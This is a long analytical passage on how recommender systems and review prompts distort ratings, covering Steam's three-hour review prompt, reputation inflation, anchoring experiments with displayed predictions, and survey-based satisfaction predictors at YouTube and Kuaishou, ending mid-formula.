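If a service has no random sample and no record of what it recommended, it may have only a table of ratings. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to work out from such a table what people would have rated, and how, without the recommender. They treat the observed ratings as the sum of "true" ratings and ratings that the recommender produced, and acknowledge that separating the two is impossible without strong assumptions. They make five:

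- The system predicts a user's rating of an item from that user's ratings of similar items, and a user who accepts the recommendation gives the predicted rating.
- Users accept recommendations at random with some probability.
- The recommender leaves each user's average rating, and the overall size of each item's ratings, about the same.
- A single number α describes the strength of the feedback, and each further round of it matters less, in proportion to α, α², α³ and so on.
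- The total effect of all the rounds stays limited, so that the recommender does not overwhelm people's own tastes.

The calculation begins with a singular value decomposition, which splits the table, after adjustment for users' averages and items' overall ratings, into separate patterns of taste and gives the strength of each. One pattern might be that people who like one science-fiction film tend to like the others. Under the five assumptions, the feedback keeps the patterns and changes only their strengths:

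observed strength = true strength / (1 − α × true strength²)

Solving this for the true strength removes the effect of the feedback. With α = 1, an observed strength of 1 falls to 0.62, while an observed strength of 0.1 falls only to 0.099. The method therefore shrinks the strongest patterns most, on the assumption that recommenders exaggerate them most.

Sinha and colleagues then estimated the share of ratings that a recommender had affected. It was 4% to 5% for two sets of joke ratings from a site without a recommender, 27% for the Netflix Prize data, and 28% to 38% for three MovieLens datasets. In an online music experiment, it was 15% when people could see how often others had downloaded each song and 11% when they could not. This order is roughly as expected, and the method did well at finding recommended items in simulated data.

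The recovered ratings can't be checked in a comparable way, because nobody knows what ratings Netflix members would have given without Cinematch. Sinha and colleagues call the true ratings "a convenient fiction". The first assumption is also hard to reconcile with the Yahoo! study. When a listener discovers a song through LaunchCast, loves it and sincerely gives it five stars, the recommender has affected only whether that rating exists. The method attributes that rating to the recommender, just as it would a rating that the listener had raised because of a displayed prediction.

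Sinha and colleagues interpret Netflix's lower score as a sign that its recommender, Cinematch, matched people's tastes better than MovieLens's did. But the score is supposed to measure how much a recommender affected the ratings, so Netflix should have scored higher, because Cinematch drove most Netflix rentals while MovieLens members often rate films they have seen elsewhere. Beer and wine reviews also scored unexpectedly higher than reviews of other foods. Sinha and colleagues suggest that drinkers may respond to the same features, such as a wine's age or a beer's strength. If so, the higher scores reflect shared tastes, which the method wrongly counts as a recommender's influence.

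## Steam: how a playtime-triggered prompt changed what a review score shows

Steam, a large store for PC games, affects its ratings by choosing whom to ask, whereas LaunchCast did so by choosing which songs people heard. Since October 2019, Steam has prompted players to review a game after they have spent some time playing it, so a form of engagement determines who is asked. In *Ask More, Hear Less*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied how these prompts affected review scores.

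The study is about how Steam asks players for reviews, not a change in how it ranks or recommends games. Valve, the company behind Steam, tells developers in Steamworks' *User Reviews* that a game's review score doesn't affect its algorithmic visibility unless the score falls below 40%.

A Steam reviewer either recommends a game or does not, and can add a comment. The score is the percentage of reviews that are positive. Steam shows one score for the past 30 days and one for the game's lifetime, each with a label such as "Very Positive". The labels change at 95, 80, 70, 40 and 20%, and some also depend on the number of reviews. Valve told Kotaku (2019) that it wanted the prompt to "include more voices in the system". The daily number of reviews on Steam roughly quadrupled, from some 17,000 to 70,000.

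### The jump at three hours

Valve does not publish when the prompt appears, but every review displays how long its author had played. Chen and colleagues found 2,316 reviews written at 179 minutes of play and 11,163 at 180 minutes in the data after the launch. Before the launch, the counts were 3,255 and 3,390. They inferred that the first prompt appears at three hours, with others at 10 hours, 30 hours and beyond.

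The main dataset holds 21.6 million reviews of 315 popular games and ends in January 2021. The study uses a difference-in-discontinuities design, which measures the jump in the share of positive reviews at three hours of play after the prompt launched and subtracts the jump at the same point before the launch. Comparing reviews on either side of three hours separates the prompt from broader changes over the period, such as the pandemic, and subtracting the earlier jump removes any difference that was already there. The share jumped by 7.4 percentage points after the launch and 0.8 before, so the estimated effect is 6.6 points. This assumes that nothing else specific to three hours of play changed at the same time.

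Within half an hour of the threshold, there were 4.25 reviews above it for every review below, compared with 0.97 before the launch. About 96% of the added reviews were positive, compared with 86% of those just below the threshold. If 100 voluntary reviews are 86% positive and 325 added ones are 96% positive, the combined score is about 94%, a rise of 8 points without any of the original reviewers changing their minds.

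The prompt reaches people who have kept playing, so someone who gives up on a game after an hour never sees it. In the games with enough reviews in both periods, positive reviews per day rose 2.81-fold across all playtimes, while negative ones rose 1.25-fold. Most of this difference looks like a change in who leaves reviews. But some players may also rate a game more kindly when answering a quick question than when writing a review on their own initiative, which would be scale shift. Separating the two effects would require Valve to prompt players at random.

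### Comparing games and noticing a decline

A buyer can use the score to choose between games or to see whether a game has got worse, since developers keep changing games after selling them. The prompt affected these two uses differently.

If the prompt multiplied every game's ratio of positive to negative reviews by the same factor, the games would stay in the same order. The average factor was about 2.3, which would raise a score of 60% to 78% and one of 80% to 90%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to about 13. The factor varied between games, so some changed places. With 50 reviews sampled per game, the rank correlation between players' scores and the critics' averages on Metacritic fell only from 0.42 to 0.41. With 200 reviews per game it fell by 0.032, and Chen and colleagues could not rule out a fall larger than 0.05, the most they had decided to treat as negligible. Agreement was lower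 again by 2021–22, perhaps partly because games had changed and critics seldom revise their scores when that happens.

To study declines, the researchers used reviews written in the first two hours of play, before the prompt appears. They measured pass-through, the share of a monthly change in these early reviews that also showed up in reviews written later in play. After the prompt's launch, pass-through dropped from 0.73 to 0.18 for reviews written at three to four hours, just above the prompt's threshold, but only from 0.81 to 0.64 for those written at two to three hours, just below it. A 10-point fall in a game's early reviews then went with a fall of only 1.8 points just above the threshold. The researchers found no similar break at other cutoffs between 2 and 12 hours.

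Part of the drop is arithmetic. Let L be the number of positive reviews and V the number of negative ones, so that the score is R = L/(L + V). Let x = ln(L/V), the log odds of a positive review. Then R = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and differentiating gives

dR = R(1 − R) dx

The closer a score is to 100%, the less it moves for the same change in x. Suppose x falls by 0.5, which cuts the number of positive reviews per negative one by about 39%. The formula gives a fall of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08, or 8 points, for a game at 80%, and 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 points, for a game at 95%. The formula is exact only for very small changes. The actual falls are 9.2 and 3.0 points, but the first is still about three times the second.

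This ceiling effect would disappear if Steam displayed log odds, but even on that scale pass-through fell from 0.85 to 0.57 just above the threshold, while it hardly changed just below (0.89 to 0.86). Chen and colleagues estimate that the ceiling and the weaker response of the added reviews contributed about equally to the loss. In each game's worst months for early reviews, 81.4% of reviews at two to three hours were positive, compared with 88.1% in other months. Among added reviews just above the threshold, the positive share was 96.1% in the worst months and 97.0% in other months. In log odds, this drop was about half as large as the one at two to three hours.

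Perhaps people still playing after three hours mostly report whether the game suits them, and the people most annoyed by a bad update have already left, but the study has no direct data on players who left. The evidence for the weaker response is also less firm than the evidence for the overall loss. The log-odds result was statistically significant in only 13 of 24 alternative versions of the analysis, while the percentage-point result was significant in 22.

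### Sensitivity and criterion

A score that moves less may contain less information, or the same information on a compressed scale. Chen and colleagues distinguish these possibilities with signal detection theory, a framework for evaluating detectors such as medical tests. Sensitivity is how well the evidence separates a real change from ordinary variation, and the criterion is how much evidence is required before the detector responds. A smoke alarm adjusted to go off only in thick smoke will miss more fires and react less often to burnt toast, although its sensor is as good as before. Steam's labels also have a criterion, because a score must cross a fixed boundary before the label changes.

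The researchers applied the label boundaries separately to reviews just above and just below three hours. They defined a downturn as a fall in a game's early reviews to at least 10 points below their median for the previous six months, and a calm month as one in which those reviews stayed within 5 points of that median. They counted a fall in the label as a hit during a downturn and as a false alarm in a calm month.

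| Reviews | Hits before | Hits after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 hours of play | 47% | 41% | 18% | 11% |
| 3–4 hours of play | 42% | 12% | 14% | 8% |

If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

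A higher c means a more cautious label. After a small correction for extreme rates, c nearly doubled above the threshold, from 0.64 to 1.25, and rose less just below it, from 0.50 to 0.74. The hit rates are based on only 72 downturn months before the launch and 32 after. Relative to the band below, the label's hit rate above the threshold fell by an estimated 23 points (95% interval from a 50-point loss to a 3-point gain).

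To test whether the reviews themselves had become less informative, the researchers ignored the labels and measured the correlation between the log odds in each band and the early reviews. With only 20 reviews from each band per month, the correlation fell by 0.09 more above the threshold than below it. With all the reviews, the difference was 0.03, with an interval from a loss of 0.13 to a gain of 0.06. Each review above the threshold therefore became less informative about change, but there were many more of them to average.

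The study's model shows how these effects can offset each other. Let n be the number of reviews, φ the fraction of the log-odds response that remains, and primes the values after the prompt. The ratio of signal to sampling noise is then multiplied by

φ × √[n′R′(1 − R′) / (nR(1 − R))]

Suppose φ is 0.7 and the score rises from 86% to 94%. The ratio falls to about 0.48 of its old value if the number of reviews stays the same, and to about 0.96 if the number quadruples. The 0.96 figure is an upper limit, because more reviews do not reduce other kinds of noise.

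Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompt changed the display much more than the information behind it. That is reasonable, but "no detectable loss" does not rule out a real one. A fall of 0.13 would be about a third of the correlation before the launch. Above the threshold, the label's d′ also fell, from 0.86 to 0.31, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the prompt was responsible. Sorting scores into a few broad labels may discard information that the underlying reviews still contain.

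Early reviews are not a perfect guide to a game's quality either. They did not become more negative when games had outages, lost progress or other failures that developers had acknowledged in announcements. The score over all reviews did fall, by 1.0 point before the prompt's launch and 2.9 after, relative to quiet periods. Failures mostly brought in more complaints, and the prompt had inflated the number of complaints less than the amount of praise. Only 25 failures after the launch had enough reviews to analyse, but they suggest that the score can still reveal an outage. Changes in new players' opinions of the game became harder to see.

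### Recalibrating the labels

The researchers recommend that platforms recalibrate their labels when they start asking for reviews. On reviews from players with just over three hours of playtime, a log-odds rule fitted to the new scale detected 25% of downturns, 12 percentage points more than the fixed label at the same false-alarm rate.

The case is weaker for the score that buyers see, which combines reviews from all playtimes. Chen and colleagues reconstructed the 30-day version and found that its label fell in 38% of downturns before the launch and 9% after, while false alarms fell from 10% to 3%. None of the rules they tried beat the label at that 3% rate. A rule based on a simple fall in points could catch 27% of downturns, but with false alarms in 10% of calm months. Valve would have to decide whether the extra warnings are worth the extra false alarms. It could not reuse an old threshold,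 since a five-point fall flagged 34% of downturns before the launch and only 5% after.

The prompt does not account for all of the public label's decline, because early reviews also became less variable and there is no comparison group. When the researchers removed the estimated added reviews from the months after the launch, the hit rate was between 13% and 30%, depending on how strongly they assumed the added reviews respond to change.

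Valve could also use all reviews to show a game's overall level and only the voluntary ones to show its recent change. Chen and colleagues suggest testing this, but note that a score based on voluntary reviews might be easier to manipulate. Another option is to change who is asked. The Epic Games store asks randomly chosen players with more than two hours of play, which leaves out people who quit sooner. Video platforms face a similar choice when they decide which viewers to survey. On November 1, 2026, Steam's labels still followed the same fixed boundaries in all 3,264 games the researchers checked.

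### When raters become more generous

Scores can also cluster near the top because people give higher ratings for the same experience. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied an online labour market where employers rate freelancers. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. Freelancers might have improved, or the market might have become better at matching them with employers, so the researchers needed another measure of satisfaction to tell whether employers were rating the same experience more highly.

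For some months the marketplace also asked employers for private feedback that it would not share with anyone else. On the same contracts, the average private score fell while the public one rose. Written comments covered a longer period. Filippas and colleagues trained a model to predict stars from the text of early reviews and applied it to later ones. Actual ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the model predicted a rise only to 4.25. Greater satisfaction therefore does not explain 0.61 of the 0.90-star increase, or about 68%. The 2019 version of the paper gives 57% with a different training period, so the exact share is uncertain. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

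The researchers attribute the rise in ratings to employers' reluctance to harm a freelancer's prospects. As high ratings become normal, a mediocre one does more damage, so employers avoid giving it and the average rises further. In March 2015 the marketplace began publishing averages of the private feedback, in batches that hid who had given which score. The private scores then started to rise, while the sentiment of the written comments changed little. Since freelancers could not easily identify a critic, fear of retaliation probably does not fully explain the rise.

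Five stars from an employer in 2015 indicated less satisfaction than five stars in 2007, which is a scale shift. The rise on Steam seems to come mainly from a change in who leaves reviews. Each recommendation may still accurately reflect one player's opinion, even though a score of 90% no longer describes the same mix of players. Filippas and colleagues also expect less scale shift in product ratings, because a reviewer has less reason to worry about harming a film or a game than a person.

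Changing the answers raters can choose from can reduce this inflation when ratings are collected. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018) reports a 90-day test on the same labour market, in which clients were randomly assigned different versions of an extra private question. On a scale from 0 to 5, 80.6% of ratings were a 5. When the answers were words, with top choices such as "Best Freelancer I've Hired", at most 35.8% of ratings used the highest answer.

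The verbal ratings also predicted behaviour better. Freelancers whom a client called the best they had hired were 1.56 times as likely as average to get another job from that client, compared with 1.18 times for those who received a 5. Any stricter top category would produce some of that difference. But the chance of rehiring also declined gradually down the verbal scale, whereas clients almost never rehired anyone they had given less than a 5, so the verbal scale captured more levels of satisfaction. Average answers did not rise during the test, although clients who gave many ratings slowly became more generous. Because the answers were private, the test does not show that clients would be as frank if each rating appeared on a freelancer's profile.

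## Experiments that showed people a predicted rating before they gave their own

A recommender can influence a user's rating by showing its own prediction first, as Netflix did with its stars. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the effect of a previously seen number on a later judgement. In a classic experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate quantities such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. Higher numbers on the wheel led to higher estimates, although everyone could see that the numbers were random.

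Most people don't know the correct answer to questions like that. Someone who has just watched a comedy presumably knows whether they enjoyed it, so it was not obvious that seeing a predicted rating would affect their own rating in the same way.

### Rating old films again

In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) had MovieLens members re-rate films. When the site showed no prediction, members' new ratings agreed well with their old ones. For other films, the site showed a "prediction" that was actually the member's old rating raised or lowered by one point. Members tended to give higher ratings after seeing the raised number and lower ones after seeing the lowered number.

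Cosley and colleagues also found that users can detect a system that manipulates its predictions. This probably limits how far a service could inflate predicted ratings before people stopped trusting them, but users might mistake a small inflation for an ordinary prediction error.

Members had seen the films some time before, so they may have relied on the predicted rating because they no longer remembered the films well. To rule out this explanation, later experiments had people watch or read something new and rate it immediately.

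### Television shows and jokes

*Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) reports three laboratory experiments in which paid participants rated items from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most saw a made-up prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5, some before the episode and some after it. Some of those who saw it beforehand also read that the recommender was in early development and that its prediction was tentative.

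The second experiment used a real recommender, trained on ratings from the first. Each of 197 people watched a show they had not seen before, for which the system predicted a rating between 2.5 and 3.5. The researchers displayed the prediction unchanged, raised it by 1.5 points, lowered it by 1.5 points, or left it out.

In the third experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes, then rated 40 more after seeing a predicted rating for each. Ten of the predictions were genuine, and the researchers had raised or lowered the other 30 by between half a point and one and a half points. About half of the participants also rated ten jokes without predictions.

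The high and low numbers in each row of the table were three points apart. The sitcom rows contain average ratings, and the last two rows contain the average difference between the rating and the system's original prediction.

| What people rated | High number | No number | Low number | Pull per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, number shown before | 3.48 | 3.22 | 2.78 | 0.23 |
| Sitcom, number shown after | 3.43 | 3.22 | 2.88 | 0.18 |
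| Sitcom, tentative number shown before | 3.08 | 3.22 | 2.83 | 0.08 |
| Various shows, prediction moved by 1.5 | +0.40 | +0.14 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Jokes, prediction moved by 1.5 | +0.53 | −0.04 | −0.53 | 0.35 |

People's ratings shifted toward the displayed prediction roughly in proportion to how much that prediction had been changed. The journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), also describes the effect as continuous and linear. So even a prediction that is wrong by half a point can shift a rating slightly.

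The same four researchers later reviewed their work in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022). They estimate the pull at about 0.35 stars per star and say it appears consistently for films, television shows, songs and jokes. The direction is consistent, but the television experiments in the table imply a pull only half to two-thirds that size. In the joke experiment, the correlation between the change in the displayed number and the resulting change in the rating also varied widely across participants, averaging 0.37 but ranging from −0.27 to 0.87.

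When the system making the predictions was described as unfinished, the gap between the high and low groups shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 points and was no longer statistically significant. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that people take the system's reliability into account. That is plausible, but the reduction of 0.45 points has a standard error of about 0.35, calculated from the published standard deviations, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The papers on the laboratory experiments report no test of whether participants noticed that the predicted ratings were false.

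According to the 2022 review, showing people an average of other users' ratings shifted their own ratings of jokes toward it about as much as showing a personalised prediction did, and showing both did not increase the effect. So Netflix members who mistook their personalised stars for a public average may have been influenced by them just as much.

### A changed report or a changed experience

A displayed prediction of 4.5 could raise a viewer's rating in two ways. The viewer may enjoy the episode exactly as much as they would have anyway but rate it 3.5 instead of 3, which would be a scale shift. Or the viewer, expecting an excellent comedy, may watch it in a better mood and laugh more, in which case the higher rating would accurately reflect greater enjoyment.

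A predicted rating shown after the episode can't have changed the experience of watching it, but it still produced a gap of 0.55 points, so at least part of the effect must arise after viewing. Cosley and colleagues' experiment supports this too, because members had watched the films before they saw the altered predictions.

It is harder to say whether the number also changes the experience of watching. Adomavicius and colleagues argue that it probably does not, because showing the number before the episode had no significantly greater effect on ratings than showing it afterwards. But the difference between the two effects was 0.15 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.8, so a sizeable effect on the experience remains possible. People who saw the number after the episode also had it fresher in mind when they gave their rating, which may have strengthened its influence on their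 answer and hidden an effect on the experience in the other group. A better test would measure enjoyment during the episode, for example by recording how often people laughed.

A predicted rating shown after someone watches an episode could also change their opinion of it. A viewer who learns that the system expected a 4.5 might recall the best jokes and decide that the episode was rather good. Researchers can't tell from the timing of the prediction alone whether the viewer's opinion changed or only the rating they gave.

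The review describes a more informative experiment from 2018. Participants listened to song samples and named the price they would pay for each song, between 0 and 99 cents. Raising the displayed rating by one star increased that price by almost 20%. Participants had a reason to answer carefully because they could buy the songs, and they couldn't just copy the star rating as a price in cents. The rating therefore seems to have affected how much they valued a song, at least at that moment.

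According to the review, it is still an open question whether the effect lasts for days or weeks. Researchers could ask the same people to rate the item again a month later without showing them a predicted rating. If the effect had disappeared, the first rating would have reflected a temporary influence. If it remained, people's opinions might have changed, or they might just be repeating their first rating from memory.

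### Displayed predictions in a feedback loop

Services use ratings to train the model that makes the next predictions, so an anchored rating can affect the next displayed number. In an invented example, let u be people's true average opinion of a film, p the displayed score, and a the weight of that score in their answers. The average report is then

r = (1 − a)u + ap

At each retraining, the service sets the new score to the average report plus b, an amount it adds because the film is good at keeping people watching. The new score is

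p′ = (1 − a)u + ap + b

Subtracting u from both sides gives p′ − u = a(p − u) + b. Each retraining therefore keeps a fraction a of the old error and adds b. The score stops changing when p′ = p, which happens at

displayed score: u + b/(1 − a)

report: u + ab/(1 − a)

Suppose u is 3 stars and a is 0.4, slightly more than in the joke experiment. The table tracks two films, one with an engagement bias of 0.5 and one with no engagement bias but a first displayed score that is one star too high.

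| Retrainings so far | Displayed, b = 0.5 | Report, b = 0.5 | Displayed, b = 0 | Report, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.40 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.20 | 3.40 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 3.28 | 3.16 | 3.06 |
| 3 | 3.78 | 3.31 | 3.06 | 3.03 |
| Eventually | 3.83 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

With b = 0.5, the errors settle at 0.83 stars in the displayed score and 0.33 in the reported rating. Without anchoring, the displayed score would be wrong by only 0.5 stars and the reported ratings would be correct. With no engagement bias, the initial error shrinks to 40% of its previous size at each retraining and dies out. In this model, anchoring therefore enlarges an error that something else keeps adding and passes part of it on to the ratings, but doesn't sustain an error by itself.

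The errors depend a good deal on the size of a. When a is 0.2, which is closer to the television results, they settle at about 0.63 and 0.13.

The ratings can also put films in the wrong order. If people like a second film equally well but its engagement bias is −0.5, its reported ratings settle at 2.67. The two films then appear to differ by two-thirds of a star, entirely because of engagement.

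The service would have trouble noticing the problem. It shows 3.83 for the first film and the average report is 3.33, so its prediction appears to be off by 0.5 stars when the actual error is 0.83. The joke experiment hints that showing people a prediction makes it look more accurate. The root mean squared difference between ratings and predictions was about 1.07 points when people saw no number and 0.99 when they saw the genuine prediction, a reduction of 8%. For comparison, winning the Netflix Prize required a 10% reduction. However, the jokes without a number came last and fewer people rated them, and the television experiment showed no improvement. A weighted average with a = 0.35 would also imply a larger reduction, unless much of the difference between ratings and predictions was noise in people's answers, so the formula is only a rough description of what people do.

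The example also assumes that the same kind of people keep rating the film, and that errors in one film's ratings don't affect predictions for others. In a real service, a film whose score is too low may stop receiving the ratings that would correct it, as with the songs LaunchCast no longer played. In collaborative filtering, a distorted rating also changes which users and items look similar.

*Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems’ Performance* studies the loop in a simulation of a whole recommender. Biased ratings made predictions less accurate over time, and users ended up with less relevant and less varied items. Large biases did disproportionately more damage than small ones, and the damage was greater for less popular items and those with less distinctive content. These results don't contradict the example, where the error fades only because nothing else in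 the system sustains it. A simulation also relies on assumptions about how people choose and rate items, and no experiment has yet tracked the loop on a live service for long enough to check them.

### Removing the anchor

If a service has recorded the number each person saw and knows a, it can solve the formula for the opinion:

u = (r − ap)/(1 − a)

For a rating of 3.5 given after a displayed 4.5, a = 0.4 implies a true opinion of 2.83, while a = 0.2 implies 3.25. Participants in the joke experiment differed so much that a correction using one value of a for everybody will be wrong for many people. It would wrongly lower a 3.5 from someone whose rating never depended on the display. Dividing by 1 − a also magnifies any noise in the rating.

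*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* tested algorithms that adjust ratings after people submit them and found this approach very problematic, probably because the strength of anchoring varies between users and between items. The simulation study likewise found that historical ratings alone are unlikely to be enough to correct the bias. When a user gives a high rating after seeing a high prediction, the prediction may have influenced the user or may have been right, and the two numbers alone can't distinguish these cases.

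Zhang, Zhao and Lui (2017), whose work the 2022 review summarises, assume that people move towards earlier ratings that are close to an item's quality but react against ratings that are far from it, as a disappointed viewer might. Their correction for this influence made predictions of ratings somewhat more accurate. This is weak evidence that the correction worked if the ratings used to test it were also influenced by earlier ratings.

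Changing how the prediction is displayed has worked better. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, compared seven ways of presenting a prediction. Graphical displays biased ratings less than numerical ones, but no design eliminated the bias. The bias was stronger when the prediction had the same format as the user's rating, which is a reason not to show predicted stars to someone who is about to give stars.

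Leaving out the predicted rating altogether was more effective. In a later experiment that the review describes, lists of recommended items pulled people's ratings toward the predicted ones when the predictions were shown, but had no discernible effect on ratings when they weren't. A feed can therefore rank items by engagement without anchoring people's ratings if it doesn't display a score, although the ranking still affects who rates which items.

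Hiding predicted ratings takes away information that might help people choose. Showing the prediction beforehand and hiding it when people rate would not remove its influence, because participants who saw the number only before the sitcom were still influenced by it more than twenty minutes later. A service could instead hide the score from a random sample of users from the start and use their ratings as a check on everyone else's. In the invented example, the sample's average would be 3.00 stars, compared with 3.33 among everyone else.

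## YouTube and Kuaishou: predicting the survey answers most viewers never give

Several video platforms, including Meta's, ask a few viewers what they thought of a video and use the answers to train a survey predictor, a model that estimates how each viewer would answer for any video. YouTube and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, both use such answers in their recommendations, but turn them into a ranking in different ways.

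### Valued watchtime

YouTube added watch time to its recommender in 2012, after noticing that people often clicked on videos they did not watch. Cristos Goodrow, who had spent over a decade building the recommender, wrote in 2021 that watch time had a weakness too. He had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

The company therefore measures "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos they consider valuable. Its surveys ask viewers to rate a video they watched from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts, and it counts in full, so an hour spent on a three-star video adds nothing to the total.

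Few viewers fill in these surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict the answers for everybody. It keeps some real answers out of the training data and compares them with the predictions. But high satisfaction does not guarantee a recommendation. YouTube demotes videos claiming that the Earth is flat, for example, even though some viewers may be very satisfied with them.

### From a few answers to a score for every view

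The 2021 account does not explain how the predictor works. Google, which owns YouTube, has published two papers about similar predictors on a large commercial platform that it does not name. The more complete description comes from Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, a paper that first circulated in 2022. Their system works in five steps:

1. The platform picks a video or other item from a user's recent history and asks how satisfying it was, on a scale from one to five. About 2% of users respond, so only one in thousands of recorded interactions comes with an answer.
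2. The researchers label fours and fives as satisfying and lower answers as unsatisfying.
3. A neural network learns to predict this label from the item, its creator, the time the user spent on it, the user's history, and circumstances such as the device. Most answers are high, so the researchers give the unsatisfying ones three to five times as much weight in training. They then adjust the predictions to match the real proportions again.
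4. For every interaction, with or without a survey, the network estimates the probability that the user would have called the item satisfying.
5. The system multiplies the engagement reward for that interaction by the probability, or sets the reward to zero if the probability is below 0.75. The recommender learns to choose items that earn high rewards.

The probability in step 4 has a clear meaning. If the network is right, about 90 of every 100 interactions with a probability of 0.9 would get four or five stars if everyone answered. The reward in step 5 is harder to interpret. In this invented example, the engagement reward is the number of minutes watched:

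| Video | Minutes watched | Probability of 4 or 5 stars | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.95 | 7.6 |
| B | 15 | 0.80 | 12.0 |
| C | 30 | 0.70 | 0 |

Video C gets no reward despite having the longest viewing time. B gets a larger reward than A, even though fewer people would be satisfied with B. Above the threshold, the probability can change a reward by at most a third, while viewing times can differ many times over. The survey answers therefore mainly determine which videos get a reward at all, and engagement mostly determines its size. The threshold also mattered in live tests, where multiplying by the probability without it reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement.

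Christakopoulou and colleagues also examined whether the answers contain information that behaviour doesn't, using more than two million interactions with a survey response. People who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item, but ratings varied widely among people who had finished the same share. Some of that variation must be noise. But the network predicted answers better from the item's identity alone than from the time spent on it alone, so the answers contain information that viewing time lacks.

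The user's history and circumstances alone predicted the answers as well as all the information about the item did. This may be partly because some people rate more strictly than others. Someone who seldom gives more than three stars will have a low predicted probability for almost everything, so the threshold will set most of their rewards to zero. The recommender would learn less from strict raters than from generous ones, even if both enjoyed what they watched equally.

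### People who do not answer

Google's other paper, *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020), addresses nonresponse. Response rates were higher where satisfaction was higher, so a predictor trained only on the answers would give too much weight to satisfied people.

The researchers gave their network a second output that predicts whether a user will respond to a survey. They weighted each answer by the inverse of that probability, the method Schnabel and colleagues applied to song ratings. To keep a few unlikely respondents from dominating the training, they limited the weights to between the inverses of the 75th and 25th percentiles of the predicted response rate. If those percentiles are 3% and 1%, the weights run from 33 to 100, and an answer from someone with a 0.2% chance of responding gets a weight of 100 instead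 of 500. The limit makes training more stable but leaves the people least likely to answer underrepresented.

The weighted model made smaller errors for users who were unlikely to respond, without making larger errors for the others. In a live test, engagement that users found unsatisfying fell overall. It fell most among users with the lowest response rates and rose slightly among those with the highest.

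As with the coat ratings, the weights correct only for differences in response that the recorded features can predict. Testing the predictor on held-back answers, as YouTube does, would not reveal any remaining bias, because those answers also come from people who responded.

### Results at Google and YouTube's current account

In a live experiment lasting more than a month, Christakopoulou and colleagues compared their reward with one based on engagement alone. Five-star answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Likes rose by 0.53% and dismissals fell by 3.03%, although the researchers had not used either to train the satisfaction predictor.

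The researchers' main measure, engagement that a separate model predicted to be satisfying, rose by 0.23%. That model also predicts survey responses, so it may make the same mistakes about people who do not respond. The actual survey answers and the dismissals are a useful second check. The effects are small, but the researchers changed only one of several systems that propose candidates, and a different model made the final selection.

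YouTube still runs surveys. Its help page *How YouTube recommendations work* lists them among eight primary signals and says they help YouTube understand "satisfaction, not just watch time". The page also says that homepage recommendations rely primarily on watch history. In its advice to creators, YouTube says the recommender has two goals, to help people find videos they want to watch and to satisfy viewers over the long term. Neither page mentions valued watchtime or a four-star cut-off, so outsiders cannot tell whether YouTube still uses that measure.

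How much the surveys count relative to viewing matters for a dispute that reached court in February 2026. The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) reports that a lawyer in a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction questioned Goodrow about an old company goal of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. Goodrow replied that YouTube "is not designed to maximize time", according to Dawn. The existence of satisfaction surveys supports him to some extent, but a recommender can use surveys and still depend mostly on viewing time.

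### Kuaishou's one-tap question

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes EASQ, a system Kuaishou uses to rank short videos. The question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears at the bottom of the screen while the video plays, and the viewer can tap "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain". "Uncertain" is included so that viewers without a clear opinion do not have to invent one.

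Kuaishou shows its survey question on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those questions are answered. A million views therefore produce a million watch times but fewer than 100 survey answers. If one model were trained on both in the ordinary way, the watch times would determine nearly everything it learned.

EASQ therefore gives the survey answers their own parameters. The main model converts data about a viewer and a video into a list of numbers, h. A small add-on computes a correction to that list using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs few parameters. A full correction to a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers would have a million parameters. LoRA builds the correction from two thin tables, for example 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, which have 16,000 parameters in total.

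Two branches of the model then receive the sum of h and the correction. One learns to order videos by behaviour, the other by survey answers. Training on behaviour cannot change the correction, so the main model can use what the add-on has learned from survey answers without overwriting it. Training the survey branch cannot change h.

For a video x⁺ that got a better answer than another video x⁻, the survey branch minimises

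−ln σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

where s⁺ and s⁻ are its scores for the two videos. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The survey branch estimates which video a viewer would find more satisfying, but unlike Google's predictor it does not estimate the probability of a particular answer.

A further loss transfers these preferences to the behaviour branch, whose scores are y⁺ and y⁻:

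−ln σ(0.1 × [ln(y⁺/y⁻) − ln(s⁺/s⁻)])

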